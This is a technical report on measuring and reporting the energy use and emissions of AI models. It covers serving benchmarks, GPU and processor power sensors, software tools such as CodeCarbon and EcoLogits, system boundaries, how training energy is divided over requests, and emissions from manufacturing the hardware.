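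The ML.ENERGY benchmark, from the University of Michigan group behind both Chung papers, is meant to reproduce a busy commercial server. It submits a set of requests and measures energy only while the batch is full. Requests start and finish at different moments, so their energy use can't be measured separately. To estimate the energy per request, the benchmark divides the energy used in that period by the number of tokens generated, then multiplies by the average length of an answer. It repeats this for many batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, so users can look up the set-up that uses the least energy within a chosen latency limit. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a third version in February, with reasoning tasks and B200 results.

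The fixed design suits a buyer who wants to compare two models of the same class, or a developer who wants a label that anyone can check. Its absolute figures are a poor guide to the energy use of a deployed service. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 used 12,791 Wh per 1,000 queries in one test, or 12.8 Wh each. That is more than 50 times Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt, even though Google's figure covers far more equipment. Long answers probably account for part of the gap, and a batch size of 1 for much of the rest.

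Even the ranking of models by energy use may be different in a real service than in a test at batch size 1. The 2025 benchmark paper by Chung and colleagues compares two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Phi-3 Small with 7 billion. As batches grew, the larger model came to use less energy. Mini's key-value cache takes up three times as much memory, so Mini could not handle as many requests at once.

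ML.ENERGY is more useful to an engineer choosing chips, batch sizes and precision, and its results come closer to what a well-run service could achieve. However, they are closer to the minimum energy use than to the average, because the benchmark counts only the GPUs and measures a server that always has a queue. Real traffic falls at night, and operators keep spare machines ready. A production figure has to come from the provider's own machines under its own traffic, which neither benchmark measures.

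### Cloud and edge

Edge inference means running a model on the user's own device or close to it. Published comparisons of its energy use with the cloud's seem to contradict each other. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a Samsung S24 phone used over 90 per cent less energy on text, image and text-recognition tasks than an A100, an older NVIDIA data centre GPU, rented through Google Colab. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, argues that a model usually uses more energy per token on a personal computer than in a data centre.

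Batching may well reconcile these results. A data centre GPU draws much more fixed power than a phone chip, and a rented one running a researcher's test probably serves one request at a time, so all the fixed power goes to that request. When hundreds of users share the GPU, the result can reverse.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) reports 943 J for a 256-token answer from Gemma 3 12B on a Jetson, a small NVIDIA board for robots and cameras. That is 3.7 J per token for the whole board. Qwen 3 32B, a model more than twice as large, used 0.151 J of GPU energy per token in Chung and colleagues' test on a B200 with batches of 512. Bahi adds 72 per cent to such GPU readings for the rest of the server and the building, which gives 0.26 J, a fourteenth of the Jetson's figure. But if the data centre served one request at a time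 and paid the twelvefold penalty from the H100 test, it would use about 3.2 J per token, and nearly all of its advantage would be gone. (The models and tasks differ, so only the order of magnitude means anything.)

A report on a phone or laptop should name the device and state whether the figure covers the whole device. While the model was reading an image on the Jetson, the GPU drew 29.7 W and the main processor drew another 8.1 W, which a GPU-only reading would have missed. A report that claims an advantage for either the device or the cloud should also give the batch size used in the cloud.

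### One vendor's chips

Almost every measurement in this section, and most of the published work, comes from NVIDIA hardware. Kim and colleagues list this as a bias of the field, and their inventory of tools shows how it arises. Of the 14 tools they describe, nine read power sensors, and all nine get their GPU readings through NVIDIA's software. The other five estimate energy from specifications or models. One of the nine, Zeus, now also works with AMD's GPUs, according to AI Energy Score's documentation.

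Google runs Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs, and Sustainable AI Group says no tool open to outsiders can measure their energy use directly. The group's CLEER method, published in September 2026, estimates the energy use of closed models from more than 2,400 test runs on open ones. For Gemini, the group had to extrapolate from Google's own published energy figure, using observed speed and published power data. An outside estimate for Gemini is therefore not an independent check on Google's figure.

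Batching should save energy in the same way on other makers' chips, because they also draw fixed power that can be spread across a batch. The specific numbers may differ, such as the batch size at which 8-bit formats begin to save energy. Kim and colleagues call for carbon accounting that does not depend on the vendor. Until it exists, a reporter who uses other chips should name them and describe the power readings in full, since readers will have few results to compare the readings with.

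### What a provider may withhold

Some of these fields are commercially sensitive. A competitor could use the chips per copy, the average batch size and the request rate to work out what an answer costs to produce, and a provider of a closed model may also want to hide its parameter count. Kim and colleagues report that more than 84 per cent of commercial large models released since 2022 came with no information on energy or emissions, so for most models even a partial entry would be an improvement.

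There is little point in keeping latency secret, because any customer can time the answers. The CLEER method depends on such observations. According to Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, it matches each closed model to open models with similar observed performance, then estimates its energy use from the open models' measured power curves. A provider that withholds its figures will still get such an estimate. The group says trustworthy measurements from the provider can replace it.

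Reporting the batch size as a band may be enough. With Chung and colleagues' three bands (8 to 16, 17 to 64 and 65 to 256), a reader could tell whether an 8-bit format is likely to save energy without learning much about the provider's traffic. Larger batch sizes could be reported as "over 256".

A provider can report a hardware class instead of the exact configuration. AI Energy Score uses three classes: a consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory, a single data centre GPU with 80 GB, and several data centre GPUs. Its model size limits for these classes look wrong. It assigns models of up to 66 billion parameters to the single 80 GB GPU, but a model of that size needs 158 GB at two bytes per parameter plus AI Energy Score's own 20 per cent allowance. A provider should choose the class by the GPUs it uses rather than by model size.

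A developer can also test a model confidentially by running AI Energy Score's software in a sealed container on its own H100s, then uploading the log files with a signed statement that the results are accurate. The developer must provide the precision settings, but the model stays private. The result is a benchmark figure at batch size 1, so it does not replace a production figure.

Providers that serve open models have less to keep secret. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) describes the Swedish provider's free method for calculating the emissions of each request separately, because emissions depend on the model, the time of day and whether part of the prompt was cached. Customers can track their own totals in the company's console.

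A provider that gives only a range for energy per request should say what the range covers. In Bahi's database, 103 estimates come with an interval, but some intervals give the full spread, some the middle half, some a standard deviation and some the results of different scenarios. A buyer would use "0.2 to 0.6 Wh" differently depending on whether it meant the middle half of all requests in October or the range from the best data centre to the worst.

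## Measuring the energy and reporting how it was measured

The power figure in an energy calculation can come from a data sheet, a sensor inside the equipment or a meter on the supply cable. Item 5 covers which source the reporter used and with what tool. Two careful people who run the same model on the same machine can get results that differ by a quarter if one reads the chips' sensors and the other uses a meter at the plug.

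Kim and colleagues sort the methods into these three families. The table splits physical meters further, because a meter on one server and a meter on a building measure different things.

| Method | Captures | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from specifications | A rough total for the hardware the user names | The actual draw, which changes with the load | A few minutes; no access to the machine |
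| Sensors in the GPU and processor | Each chip's draw, several times a second | Fans, disks, power-supply losses, usually memory | Free software, a login, sometimes administrator rights |
| The server's own controller | The whole server | Which program used the energy; anything brief | Administrator rights |
| Plug meter or rack power unit | Everything behind the plug | Which program used the energy; the building's cooling | Under €10 for a simple plug meter, far more for a calibrated instrument |
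| Building meter | The whole site | Which machine used the energy | Access that only the operator has |

### Estimates from specifications

ML CO2 Impact and Green Algorithms are web calculators in which the user enters the chip, the hours of use and the location. Both multiply the chip's rated power by the hours. Green Algorithms also adds 0.3725 W for each gigabyte of memory and multiplies by a PUE of 1.67 unless the user changes it. For ten hours on a 300 W GPU with 64 GB of main memory, the Green Algorithms method gives (300 + 24) × 10 × 1.67 ≈ 5,400 Wh, or 5.4 kWh, excluding the CPU.

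The specification method's weak point is that it assumes constant power. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, ran 50 image and language models on a workstation with an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, and compared the estimates with plug-meter readings. The method assumed 300 W for the GPU throughout. The workstation drew up to 534 W with the largest models and far less with the smallest, so the estimates ranged from 40 per cent too low to 40 per cent too high, and no single correction factor could fix them all.

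EcoLogits, a software library for people who use AI through a provider's interface, predicts the energy used by a request from the model's parameter count and the number of generated tokens, then applies a PUE (1.2 by default, according to Kim and colleagues). The result covers cloud servers and data centre equipment such as cooling, but not training, network traffic or the user's device (Rincé and Banse, 2025, *EcoLogits*). For closed models, the parameter count is a guess. The project publishes its guesses in a spreadsheet, EcoLogits' *Supplemental material*, with a warning that the data "might not be accurate".

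### Sensors in the chips

Most modern NVIDIA GPUs have a small resistor in the supply line. The voltage across it gives the current, and from that the power. Programs read the result through NVML, NVIDIA's management library, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on NVML. Intel and AMD processors have cumulative energy counters called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit).

Several free tools collect these readings. Zeus reads only GPUs. Carbontracker also reads the processor and memory, and can meter a few passes through the training data and extrapolate to the whole run. CodeCarbon, which has nearly 2 million downloads according to Fischer, combines GPU and processor readings with an estimate for memory. It now supports AMD's GPUs too, though fewer studies have tested the accuracy of AMD's sensors. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026)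 is among the first to examine them in detail, on supercomputers.

RAPL doesn't measure the whole machine. CodeCarbon's *RAPL Metrics* lists memory chips, disks, separate GPUs, fans and power-supply losses among the omissions. On a desktop with a 16-core AMD processor under full load, a wall meter measured about 280 W and RAPL about 172 W. RAPL readings can also overlap. On one laptop, the platform reading of 9.6 W included 3.8 W for the processor package, which in turn included 0.8 W and 0.2 W for two of its parts. A script that adds all four readings gives 14.4 W instead of the correct 9.6 W.

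### Gaps in the GPU readings

In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the power sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a program that switches between high and low power in a known pattern. On the A100 and H100, the sensor updated its reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averaged only the last 25 milliseconds, so the other 75 went unrecorded.

Suppose a chip repeatedly draws 600 W for 25 milliseconds and then 200 W for 75, for an average of 300 W. The sensor reads 600 W if its window falls on the burst and 200 W if it falls entirely in the quiet part, and the user cannot control when the window opens. For a server that runs for an hour under irregular traffic, the errors should mostly average out because the window keeps falling on different work, but they may not for a single short answer.

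Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary GPU programs once each and found that the uncorrected readings had an average error of 39 per cent against an external meter. They then repeated each program 32 times or for at least five seconds, inserted eight short pauses so that the measurement window fell on different parts of the work, ran four separate trials, and discarded the readings taken while power was still rising. These changes reduced the error to about 5 per cent.

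The remaining error came from the resistor, whose value varies from card to card. NVIDIA's documentation listed accuracy within 5 W, but the errors in the tests were roughly 5 per cent, or 35 W on a 700 W chip.

Because the software has since changed, the same command can now return a different measurement. Drivers from 2023 onwards offer an averaged and an "instant" reading. On the H100, the default is now the one-second average, and only the instant option uses the 25-millisecond window. On most other GPUs of the A100's generation, one driver version shortened the default window from one second to 100 milliseconds, and later versions changed it back. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external sensor, still reports an update rate of only about ten readings a second on NVIDIA GPUs.

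NVML also has a cumulative energy counter, which avoids reconstructing energy from occasional power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* uses it as the main measure, subtracting the reading at the start of the test from the reading at the end. The paper also samples power as a check, at 50-millisecond intervals because one-second averages blur short stretches of generation. The counter still depends on the board's own sensor, so the card-to-card error presumably remains.

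The software used to read the sensor also matters. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) trained 500 small image-recognition networks on a server with four H100s and polled nvidia-smi ten times a second. Each pass through the training data lasted about 12 seconds and should have produced over a hundred readings, but in 39 per cent of passes they got ten or fewer.

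The correlation with the meter was only 0.64 for single passes but 0.99 for whole training runs, where the errors averaged out. In a smaller follow-up that called NVML directly, the correlation was 0.99 for single passes too.

### Software against the meter

An early comparison, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), put CodeCarbon's estimates at 80 to 102 per cent of a wattmeter's reading across a personal computer and two servers, and Carbontracker's at 64 to 85 per cent. Those results are out of date, partly because CodeCarbon has since changed how it estimates the power used by memory. Up to version 2 it assumed 3 W for every 8 GB. It now estimates how many memory modules the machine has and assigns each up to 5 W.

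Kocher and colleagues tested the old rule and found that CodeCarbon's estimate was 10.3 per cent below the meter reading. The gap was this small partly by chance, because the rule greatly overestimated the power drawn by memory. It assigned 750 W to the server's 2,000 GB of memory, which actually drew 12 W. The excess offset most of the roughly 800 W of unmeasured power drawn by the rest of the server. CodeCarbon's new rule assigns at most 126 W to memory on a standard server because it counts no more than 32 modules. On this machine, upgrading would therefore improve the memory estimate but probably make the total less accurate.

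Fischer's workstation test used CodeCarbon 3.0.1, which followed the rise and fall of real consumption better than the specification method but gave results consistently 20 to 30 per cent low. Fischer concludes that published CodeCarbon figures are underestimates and suggests that the tool could build in a constant correction. But the two studies each tested one machine, with different versions of CodeCarbon, and found errors of 10 per cent and 20 to 30 per cent. That is weak evidence for a universal constant, so reporters do better to meter their own machines.

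*MÖVE* (2026), a language model benchmark for the German public sector, compared EcoLogits estimates with CodeCarbon readings in 31 runs of four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The median ratio of reading to estimate was 0.9, which *MÖVE* takes to mean that EcoLogits has no systematic bias on typical workloads.

The test cannot show that much, because CodeCarbon does not measure power at the wall. If it captured only 75 per cent of the true energy on these machines, EcoLogits was about 17 per cent too low, rather than 11 per cent too high as the raw ratio suggests. The test does support using EcoLogits to estimate the order of magnitude, at least for models whose size is public.

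### Hidden defaults

Most of these tools can produce an estimate from very little user input because they fill the gaps with defaults, which the review by Kim and colleagues lists. The default PUE is 1.0 in Eco2AI, 1.2 in EcoLogits, 1.58 in Carbontracker and 1.67 in Green Algorithms, so the estimate for 10 kWh of computing ranges from 10 to 16.7 kWh. For an unknown GPU, Green Algorithms assumes 200 W, and Cumulator, another calculator, assumes 250 W. Ten hours on such a GPU come to 3.3 kWh in Green Algorithms and 2.5 kWh in Cumulator, which applies no PUE. An H100 running near its 700 W limit would use about 7 kWh in that time.

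CodeCarbon shows how far this can go, and its developers document it frankly. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*:

- The PUE is 1.0 unless the user sets one. A value that the user does set is already in every energy figure, so someone who multiplies the output by 1.2 again has counted the overhead twice.
- If the software cannot reach a supported GPU library, it leaves the GPU out of the total altogether.
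- If it cannot read RAPL, it estimates the processor's power from its load and rated power. In CodeCarbon's *Improve Measurement Accuracy with RAPL*, the developers report that this estimate was off by between −60 and +190 per cent on the processors they profiled.
- A user who enters a wattage for the processor, perhaps hoping to improve accuracy, switches off the hardware reading.

CodeCarbon's tracking mode can also make results misleading. "Machine" mode covers the whole computer, while "process" mode estimates one program's share. The two modes use different formulas when CodeCarbon has no hardware reading. With half of a 200 W processor's capacity in use, machine mode gives 42.5 W and process mode gives 100 W, even though machine mode is meant to cover more.

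Even published research can get this wrong. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) states that its figures exclude the idle draw of a server with eight H100s because it measured language model agents in process mode. But according to CodeCarbon's documentation, process mode affects only the processor and memory, and GPU energy is always counted for the whole device. If the version of CodeCarbon used in the study worked the same way, the figures include the GPUs' idle power. Delavande and colleagues give 120 W for an idle H100, so eight of them draw nearly 1 kW.

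### What to write down

An entry for item 5 might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tools and versions | NVML energy counter, with driver version; CodeCarbon 3.0.1 in machine mode for processor and memory |
| Sampling | Counter read at the start and end of each run; power every 100 milliseconds as a check |
| Warm-up | First two minutes of each run discarded |
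| Runs | Five, of 30 minutes each, on the same GPU |
| Result and spread | 51 J per request; standard deviation 1.6 J; sensor tolerance ±5 per cent |
| Idle power | Included; the idle server draws 780 W |
| Measured | GPU and processor |
| Assumed | Memory 38 W; PUE 1.2 |

The result needs two uncertainties because repeating the measurement reduces only one of them. Suppose the five runs gave 49, 50, 51, 52 and 53 J. Their mean is 51 J and their standard deviation is 1.6 J, and more runs would make the mean more precise. But every run used the same resistor, which may be off by 5 per cent, shifting every reading by about 2.5 J in the same direction however many runs are made.

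The resistor's error largely cancels when a reporter compares two models on the same card, but a 4 per cent gap between models run on different cards may come from differences between the resistors.

A reporter who subtracts idle power should state the baseline, how they obtained it, and the figure before subtraction, because the result depends on the baseline. To isolate the GPU's share of the reading at the plug, Kocher and colleagues had to subtract the power drawn by everything else. The part of the server that no sensor covered drew 783 W when the machine was idle and 941 W when they put the processors and memory under full stress. The 158 W difference is more than the 146 W that the GPU drew in its lightest training runs. Whether idle energy belongs in the total at all depends on the boundary.

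Reporters can state the split between measured and assumed energy as a single percentage. If the sensors recorded 400 Wh for the GPU and 60 Wh for the processor, and the reporter assumed 40 Wh for memory and a PUE of 1.2, the total is 600 Wh, of which 77 per cent was measured. A report that said only "measured with CodeCarbon" would not show that the other 23 per cent came from assumptions.

Such labels would also help people who collect published figures. Bahi labels each estimate in his database as measured, modelled or disclosed without a method, with a few other labels for mixed cases. Only 22 of the 134 estimates are measured, and 98 are modelled.

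### Choosing a method

Someone with full access to the machine should read the GPU's energy counter and RAPL during the run, and measure the whole server's power with a plug meter, a rack power distribution unit or the server's own controller. The whole-server figure is the result to report, and the sensor readings show which components used the energy.

Server controllers often record power only every five minutes, so the load has to stay constant for much longer than that. Kocher and colleagues show that even these infrequent readings can calibrate a software estimate. They used the server's idle and full-stress power as lower and upper bounds, and their corrected estimates ranged from 8.9 per cent below the meter reading to 3.6 per cent above it.

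*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that external meters need dedicated equipment and do not scale easily to large clusters. One practical solution is to meter a single server of each type under a typical load, calculate its ratio of plug power to sensor power, and multiply the sensor readings of other servers of the same type by that ratio.

Customers who rent a machine can often read the GPU's energy use but not the processor's, because many systems restrict the processor's energy counters to administrators and virtual machines may not expose them. They should then report the GPU energy as measured and give a separate figure, marked as assumed, for the processor, memory and PUE. If they rent only a share of a GPU, the reading covers the whole board, including other customers' work, so it is an upper limit on the energy their own job used.

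Users who can reach a model only through an API cannot measure its energy use directly, so they should report a model-based estimate. The entry should name the estimation tool and its version, the assumed parameter count, and the token counts, including thinking tokens. It should also give a low and a high result from different assumptions, because a single figure looks more certain than it is. AI Impact Tracker's *Methodology*, for instance, describes a browser extension that applies the EcoLogits approach to ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers. The server energy figure it starts from is an estimate, because the method uses no readings from OpenAI's or Google's machines.

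## Drawing the system boundary

The system boundary, item 6 of the checklist, is the decision about what to include in the reported figure. A plug meter measures only the equipment plugged into it, but the boundary can include sources that no on-site meter covers, such as the factory that made the chips.

The boundary for a request to an AI service can widen in seven steps: the accelerators, the rest of the server, machines held in reserve, cooling and power losses, the network with storage and the user's device, training, and the manufacture and disposal of the hardware. Few published figures go beyond cooling and power losses, and most leave out reserve machines. Of the 132 estimates in Bahi's database that give an energy value, 127 count the accelerators, 112 the rest of the server and 94 the cooling and power losses. Only one counts idle machines in full, and no estimate of energy per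 task includes manufacture. Five have no stated boundary, including the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive gave for an average ChatGPT query.

### Google's four layers

Elsworth and colleagues measured the first four layers on the machines that serve Gemini. They listed every model behind the app, including the smaller ones that classify, rank and route prompts, and matched each model to the machines running it. They read the power at the machines' power supplies, so the result does not depend on the chips' own sensors. For each machine and hour they calculated:

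total energy = machine power × time allocated to the model × PUE

idle energy = idle power × idle time

cooling and power losses = machine power × time allocated to the model × (PUE − 1)

Subtracting the idle energy and the losses from the total leaves the energy of the machines at work. They split this between the accelerators and the host computer in proportion to measured power. Every part comes out of the same total, so no energy can land in two parts. They then divided by the number of prompts over a day or longer. The results for the median text prompt in May 2025, in Wh, were:

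| Layer | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle reserve | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The earlier split of the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh attributed 0.04 Wh to the choice of sites and 0.10 Wh to the boundary. That split holds only if the move to the whole fleet comes before the boundary is widened. In the reverse order, each step adds 0.07 Wh. Anyone who attributes a gap to the boundary should therefore state which sites they held fixed.

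Readers often have only an accelerator figure and want to scale it up. Bahi multiplies by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its accelerator figure across the fleet. Applied to 0.10 Wh, this gives 0.17 Wh, which is right for the efficient sites but well below the fleet's 0.24 Wh. Bahi notes that a boundary factor cannot correct for how busy the machines are. AI Energy Score suggests adding 30 per cent for the host and a PUE of 1.2, a factor of 1.56, while *MIT Technology Review* doubled the GPU energy. Applied to Google's fleet-wide accelerator figure, these rules would give 0.22 and 0.28 Wh, on either side of the measured 0.24 Wh. The host's share also varies. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives 10 to 20 per cent of server power as typical, but it was 30 per cent in Google's working machines.

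The idle layer depends on how much spare capacity an operator keeps. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), also at Google, put an idle machine's power draw at about 60 per cent of its average. At that rate, the idle energy in the Gemini figure would mean machines were idle roughly 15 per cent of the time. A smaller provider with customers in one time zone may need a larger reserve, so leaving out idle energy would distort its figure more.

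### Objections to the Gemini figure

Elsworth and colleagues' median of 0.24 Wh is one model's average energy per prompt, not the energy of an individual prompt. They calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and found which model served the middle prompt in the ranking.

Suppose model A answers 40 per cent of prompts at 0.10 Wh each, model B 35 per cent at 0.24 Wh and model C 25 per cent at 3 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh and the mean is 0.87 Wh. If 11 per cent of all prompts move from B to A, the median falls to 0.10 Wh, but the mean falls only to 0.86 Wh.

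Google says it uses the median because a few prompts with very long token counts, or on models with few users, would dominate a mean, and these outliers change a lot over time. That is a fair reason to describe typical use with the median, but the median does not help anyone who wants Google's total. It also makes the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over a year harder to interpret. Google credits a factor of 23 to model improvements, including smaller models trained with the help of larger ones, but some of the fall could come from a change in which model serves the median prompt.

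Google also gave no token count for the median prompt. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* therefore assumed 500 tokens to convert the 0.24 Wh into energy per token, which gave 0.32 Wh per thousand prompt tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand generated tokens. Both factors would halve if the true count were 1,000.

The figure of 0.26 mL of water per Gemini prompt covers only the water that evaporates in cooling Google's data centres, and omits the water that power stations use. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, by Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), shows how large that omission can be. Jean Zay, the French supercomputer on which a consortium trained Lucie, consumes 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour on site, while French electricity generation uses 0.86 litres. At the French rate, the electricity for a Gemini prompt would add another 0.21 mL, though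 Google's power comes from other grids. Elsworth and colleagues call their figure orders of magnitude smaller than earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. But the 45 mL comes from a life cycle assessment by the French company Mistral AI, so part of the gap comes from the difference in system boundaries.

Bahi found a smaller problem in Google's paper, where the text and the table give different figures for the narrow boundary. The text gives 0.01 g of CO2-equivalent and 0.15 mL of water, and the table gives 0.02 g and 0.12 mL. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* noted in August 2026 that no other frontier provider had published anything as detailed. Bahi, who began collecting sources in late October 2026, still relied on the May 2025 figures.

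### Networks, storage, devices and helper models

Elsworth and colleagues excluded the internet and the user's device because Google does not control them, and the network inside the data centre because they estimated that it uses negligible energy for a text prompt. Control determines who is responsible for an impact, but only the size of the impact determines whether leaving it out changes the result. A comparison between a cloud service and a model that runs on a phone therefore has to include the phone, whoever owns it. The network inside the data centre may also matter for a video clip.

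Storage can have a large footprint when the boundary includes training. At Jean Zay, disks accounted for 541 of the 2,169 tonnes of CO2-equivalent from manufacturing the equipment behind the H100 machines.

Drawing the boundary also means deciding which computations belong to the service. A single request may pass through a safety classifier, a router that picks the model, and a filter on the answer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* calls this the workload boundary and considers it less settled than the boundary around the equipment. Agents extend it further because their tools may run on other companies' machines. Google estimated in 2009 that a web search used 0.3 Wh. If that figure still held, an agent that ran ten searches would use 3 Wh that measurements of its own model servers would miss.

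### What counts as training

"Training energy" may refer to a single successful run. Kim and colleagues contrast this with a boundary that adds failed runs, data preparation, and the trial runs in which developers search for good settings. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* adds small-scale experiments, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and models that the developer never releases. It cites an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that final training runs account for less than half of AI companies' spending on research computing. A report that covers only the final run may therefore leave out more than half the energy.

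*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the Moshi model, asks developers to publish the footprint of the final training, of development and of the whole research project, broken down by stage. A breakdown is better than a single agreed definition because readers can add up the stages they need. Some stages will be tiny. For example, preparing the training text for Lucie emitted about 15 kg, compared with 21.1 tonnes for the training itself.

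Outsiders have to guess at these extras. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) estimated the training emissions of 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, at about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. Where they had to estimate the running time, they multiplied it by a factor to account for restarts, debugging and warm-up. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the platform's model pages have the emissions field filled in.

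Even a disclosed total can have an unclear boundary. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* quotes Meta's documentation for Llama 3.3 70B, which reports 11,390 tonnes of emissions and 7.0 million GPU-hours. If every GPU had drawn 700 W throughout, and the other equipment and the building had doubled that, the energy use would have been 9.8 GWh. Emissions would then be about 1,160 g per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the US average. The tonnage probably covers several models and the GPU-hours only one. The framework still bases its default training emissions on that tonnage.

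Many models are also built from an earlier "parent" model. A firm that fine-tunes an open model may use very little energy itself, and its report should name the parent and say whether the reported footprint includes any of the parent's training. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes that the student's footprint include the energy the teacher used to generate that output, but not the energy used to train the teacher. It compares this to recycled aluminium, whose footprint includes the remelting, while the original smelting is counted in the first product's footprint.

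The rule works when the teacher model also serves customers. If a developer trains a teacher only to produce student models and never releases it, no per-request figure includes the teacher's training. In that case, it seems fairer to count that training in the students' footprint.

### Dividing training over requests

A reporter calculates training energy per request by dividing the total training energy by the number of requests the model will answer before it is retired. Suppose training used 1,000 MWh, or a billion watt-hours. Training then adds 1 Wh per request over a billion requests, or 0.01 Wh over a hundred billion. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* lists published estimates of 1,287 MWh for GPT-3 and 433 MWh for BLOOM, an open model of similar size, so 1,000 MWh is realistic for models of that generation.

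If training a model takes 1,000 MWh and serving a request takes 0.24 Wh, the total per request depends on how many requests share the training energy. Over 1 billion requests, training adds 1 Wh to each, for a total of 1.24 Wh. Over 100 billion, it adds 0.01 Wh, for a total of 0.25 Wh. Training therefore makes up about 80 per cent of the first total and 4 per cent of the second. Widening the training boundary to include another 1,500 MWh of experiments and failed runs raises the amounts added to 2.5 Wh and 0.025 Wh.

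Outsiders rarely know the number of requests, which providers keep confidential because it reveals the size of their business. While a model is in service, even its provider can only forecast the final number. One model may also answer requests through an app, a programming interface and other companies' products. If the model is open, anyone can run a copy, and no one counts the requests across all copies.

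In *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, Kron (2026) guesses GPT-4's lifetime queries from the number of weekly ChatGPT users, assuming a constant number of queries per user, and gives the total as 0.9 trillion in one place and 1.4 trillion in another. The estimate attributes every ChatGPT request of the period to GPT-4 and leaves out requests through the programming interface. Dividing an assumed 10,000 tonnes of training emissions by 1.4 trillion gives 0.007 g per query, but the paper prints a number a thousand times smaller because it labels kilograms as grams. Either number is small next to Kron's own estimate of at least 0.44 g for running a query, but 0.007 g would be a noticeable addition to Google's 0.03 g.

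A forecast of total requests can also be wrong. Suppose the developer in the example expected a hundred billion requests and assigned 0.01 Wh of training energy to each, then retired the model after twenty billion. Those requests account for 200 MWh of the training energy, and the other 800 MWh go unreported. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* says that developers should spread training over the model's actual life, however short, which means correcting the published figure afterwards.

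The same framework recommends reporting training separately from the energy used to serve requests. In its example of a small financial firm, training makes up 32 to 56 per cent of the footprint depending on the assumed lifetime number of tokens, so this one assumption could outweigh the better-known parts. Kim and colleagues suggest adding the training share to the serving figure for product and policy comparisons. A report can follow both recommendations by giving the training total, the assumed number of requests and the resulting training share per request, so that a reader with a better count can recalculate the share.

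### Making and scrapping the hardware

Schneider and colleagues published the first manufacturing figures for AI accelerators, covering five of Google's TPUs. For the newest, TPU v6e, they calculate 692 kg of CO2-equivalent per chip, of which 323 kg is for the chip itself, 260 kg for its share of the host computer, and 109 kg for its share of the data centre building.

Over six years of use, electricity at the average intensity of the local grids adds 5,759 kg, so embodied emissions are 11 per cent of the total. If Google's clean energy purchases are counted (market-based accounting), electricity emissions fall to 2,141 kg and the embodied share rises to 24 per cent. In a scenario where clean power covers 90 per cent of demand, matched by place and hour, electricity emissions are about 509 kg and the same hardware has an embodied share of 58 per cent.

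Differences in the carbon intensity of electricity grids account for most of the dispute over embodied emissions. Kim and colleagues report that many studies find operational emissions dominant, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* lists this as an area of emerging consensus. But Léobet and colleagues attribute 46 per cent of the annual footprint of Jean Zay's H100 machines to manufacturing. That figure includes 18 tonnes a year of refrigerant leaks and backup diesel, which are operational. Without them, the share is 42 per cent. The French grid emits only 21.7 g per kilowatt-hour. On a grid that emits 400 g, the embodied share of the same machines, used the same way, would be about 4 per cent.

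Some of the disagreement comes from how people state the embodied share. *Green500* (2026), which describes preparing an H100 cluster called Kuma for a ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers, calculates 23 g of embodied emissions per GPU-hour against roughly 40 to 500 g from electricity. It puts embodied emissions at 10 to 60 per cent of electricity emissions, although its own figures put the low end nearer 5 per cent. As a share of embodied and electricity emissions combined, the range is 4 to 37 per cent.

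The assumed hardware lifetime also affects the footprint. Léobet and colleagues spread the manufacture of the computing nodes over ten years, six of intensive use and four of lighter use. Spreading it over five years would double the nodes' yearly manufacturing footprint and raise manufacturing from 42 to 51 per cent of the total. The Kuma calculation assumes six years at full use, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assumes four years at half use for large cloud companies. A chip that works half the time for four years delivers a third as many hours as one that works all the time for six, so each hour carries three times the embodied emissions.

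Manufacturing data are sparse. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) estimate that making one H100 emits 225 kg, against NVIDIA's own figure of 164 kg. They consider the two results consistent, but the component figures differ much more than the totals. They estimate 176 kg for memory and 16 kg for the processor, while NVIDIA gives 68 kg and 41.5 kg. The totals are close partly because these differences offset each other. A report that includes embodied emissions should therefore name the source of its hardware figure.

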